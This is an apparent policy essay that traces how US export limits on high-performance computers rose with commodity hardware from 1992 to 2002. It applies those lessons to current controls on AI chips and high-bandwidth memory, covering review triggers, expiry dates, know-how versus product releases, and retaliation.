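American limits on computer exports show what happens when a controlled product becomes common. The government measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a certain level. The table gives that level for countries such as China and Russia, with the dates when presidents announced the later changes. It draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

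| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilians |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military users, 20,000 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for everyone |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Without the increases, the Commerce Department would have had to license exports of ordinary desktop computers. A new desktop in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

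Buyers could also link small computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) described clusters of freely available machines that reached 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory warned that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Clusters were harder to run than a single large computer, so the limit still caused buyers some inconvenience, but it no longer stopped them from getting the computing power.

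The government nevertheless seems to have made the last increase too early. By law, the president had to tell Congress whether other countries sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses such machines had, and how those uses would affect national security. The report to Congress said that ten companies would be selling servers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server by May. The claim came from the industry, and Commerce officials said they lacked the resources to do their own study. The report barely addressed the other two questions, although computers up to the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Pentagon's needs.

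The Commerce Department replied that it had reviewed the matter thoroughly, and the State Department said that computer clusters had already made the limit unenforceable. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS but agreed to 190,000 that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The United States was probably right to raise its limit but did so a year or so too early. There was little reason to hurry, because in 2001 exporters had applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and the Commerce Department had approved 15 of them.

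The limits on AI chips should last longer than those of the 1990s on computers. Many companies made fast processors then, and anyone could link them, whereas today's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory and advanced foundries that very few companies have. The November 2026 rule on data centres also counts the total computing power a customer can use, so linking weaker chips there doesn't get around it.

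### Rules for review

When a stage is no longer scarce, buyers in the restricted country stop paying extra for the foreign product, and that country's companies start to export their own. Licensing officials approve nearly every application, as they did for computers in 2001. By these signs, Nvidia's best chips are still scarce in China, where the price of an H200 server has tripled in a year.

The Bucy report advised deciding in advance when to loosen a control. BIS could do this by committing to review the HBM control once Chinese memory goes into more than half of the Chinese AI chips that use HBM. Epoch's figures put that share at about a third in 2026 (240,000 of 750,000). BIS could also set a trigger for tightening, such as smuggled HBM going into more than a fifth of those chips. A rival's announcement of a new chip would trigger neither. This is an advantage because announcements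 are easy to make and put pressure on officials to act.

Triggers set in advance help only if somebody checks them. The three questions about computers were sensible, but the government raised the limit without properly answering them. The checkers should probably not work for the exporters or the licensing office, and they need a budget for finding out what foreign companies sell.

Controls should also expire unless officials renew them. Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* explains that Congress had written the satellite rule into law with no end date, so the president could not move satellites off the munitions list until Congress changed the law in late 2012. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the computer controls, but a 1998 law required him to keep them. With an expiry date, people who want to keep a control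 have to justify it. But a rival may wait out a fixed final date, so a renewable term of two or three years seems better.

Releasing know-how calls for more caution than releasing products, because a government can stop selling chips next year but cannot take back what it has taught. Suppose officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that a stage still matters, and could find out by waiting a year, at a cost of $500 million in lost profit. If they wrongly release know-how, the damage is $5 billion. If they wrongly release a product, they can stop sales after a year, and the damage is $1 billion:

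know-how: 0.3 × $5 billion = $1.5 billion, more than the cost of waiting

product: 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million, less than the cost of waiting

States should release the product now and hold back the know-how until they are more certain. Machines fall between the two because their buyers still need parts and servicing.

### Retaliation and substitution

Some drawbacks of a control grow each time a state uses it. The first refusal to sell catches customers unprepared, but by the third they have stockpiles and other suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with new Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already supplied them earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. These results do not measure the quality of the goods, so the replacements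 may have been worse. Even so, the sales give the new suppliers money and practice to improve, as has happened with Chinese lithography.

How the other side can retaliate depends on the controls available to it. Goujon and colleagues rate China dominant in critical raw materials, and in 2025 it cut off exports of rare earths and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to let Nvidia resume sales to China to restart the shipments. China had thus used a control on one stage to loosen an American control on another. But the cutoff also gave China's customers a reason to finance competitors.

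Officials can add these costs to the earlier calculation. If the rival in that example retaliates by withholding a material, at a cost of $4 billion to the first country's industry, the ban's total cost rises from $5.4 billion to $9.4 billion, or about $1.9 billion for each of the five years of lead. If the replacement suppliers also help the rival reach the capability in year 6 instead of year 8, the lead shrinks to three years and each year costs more than $3 billion.
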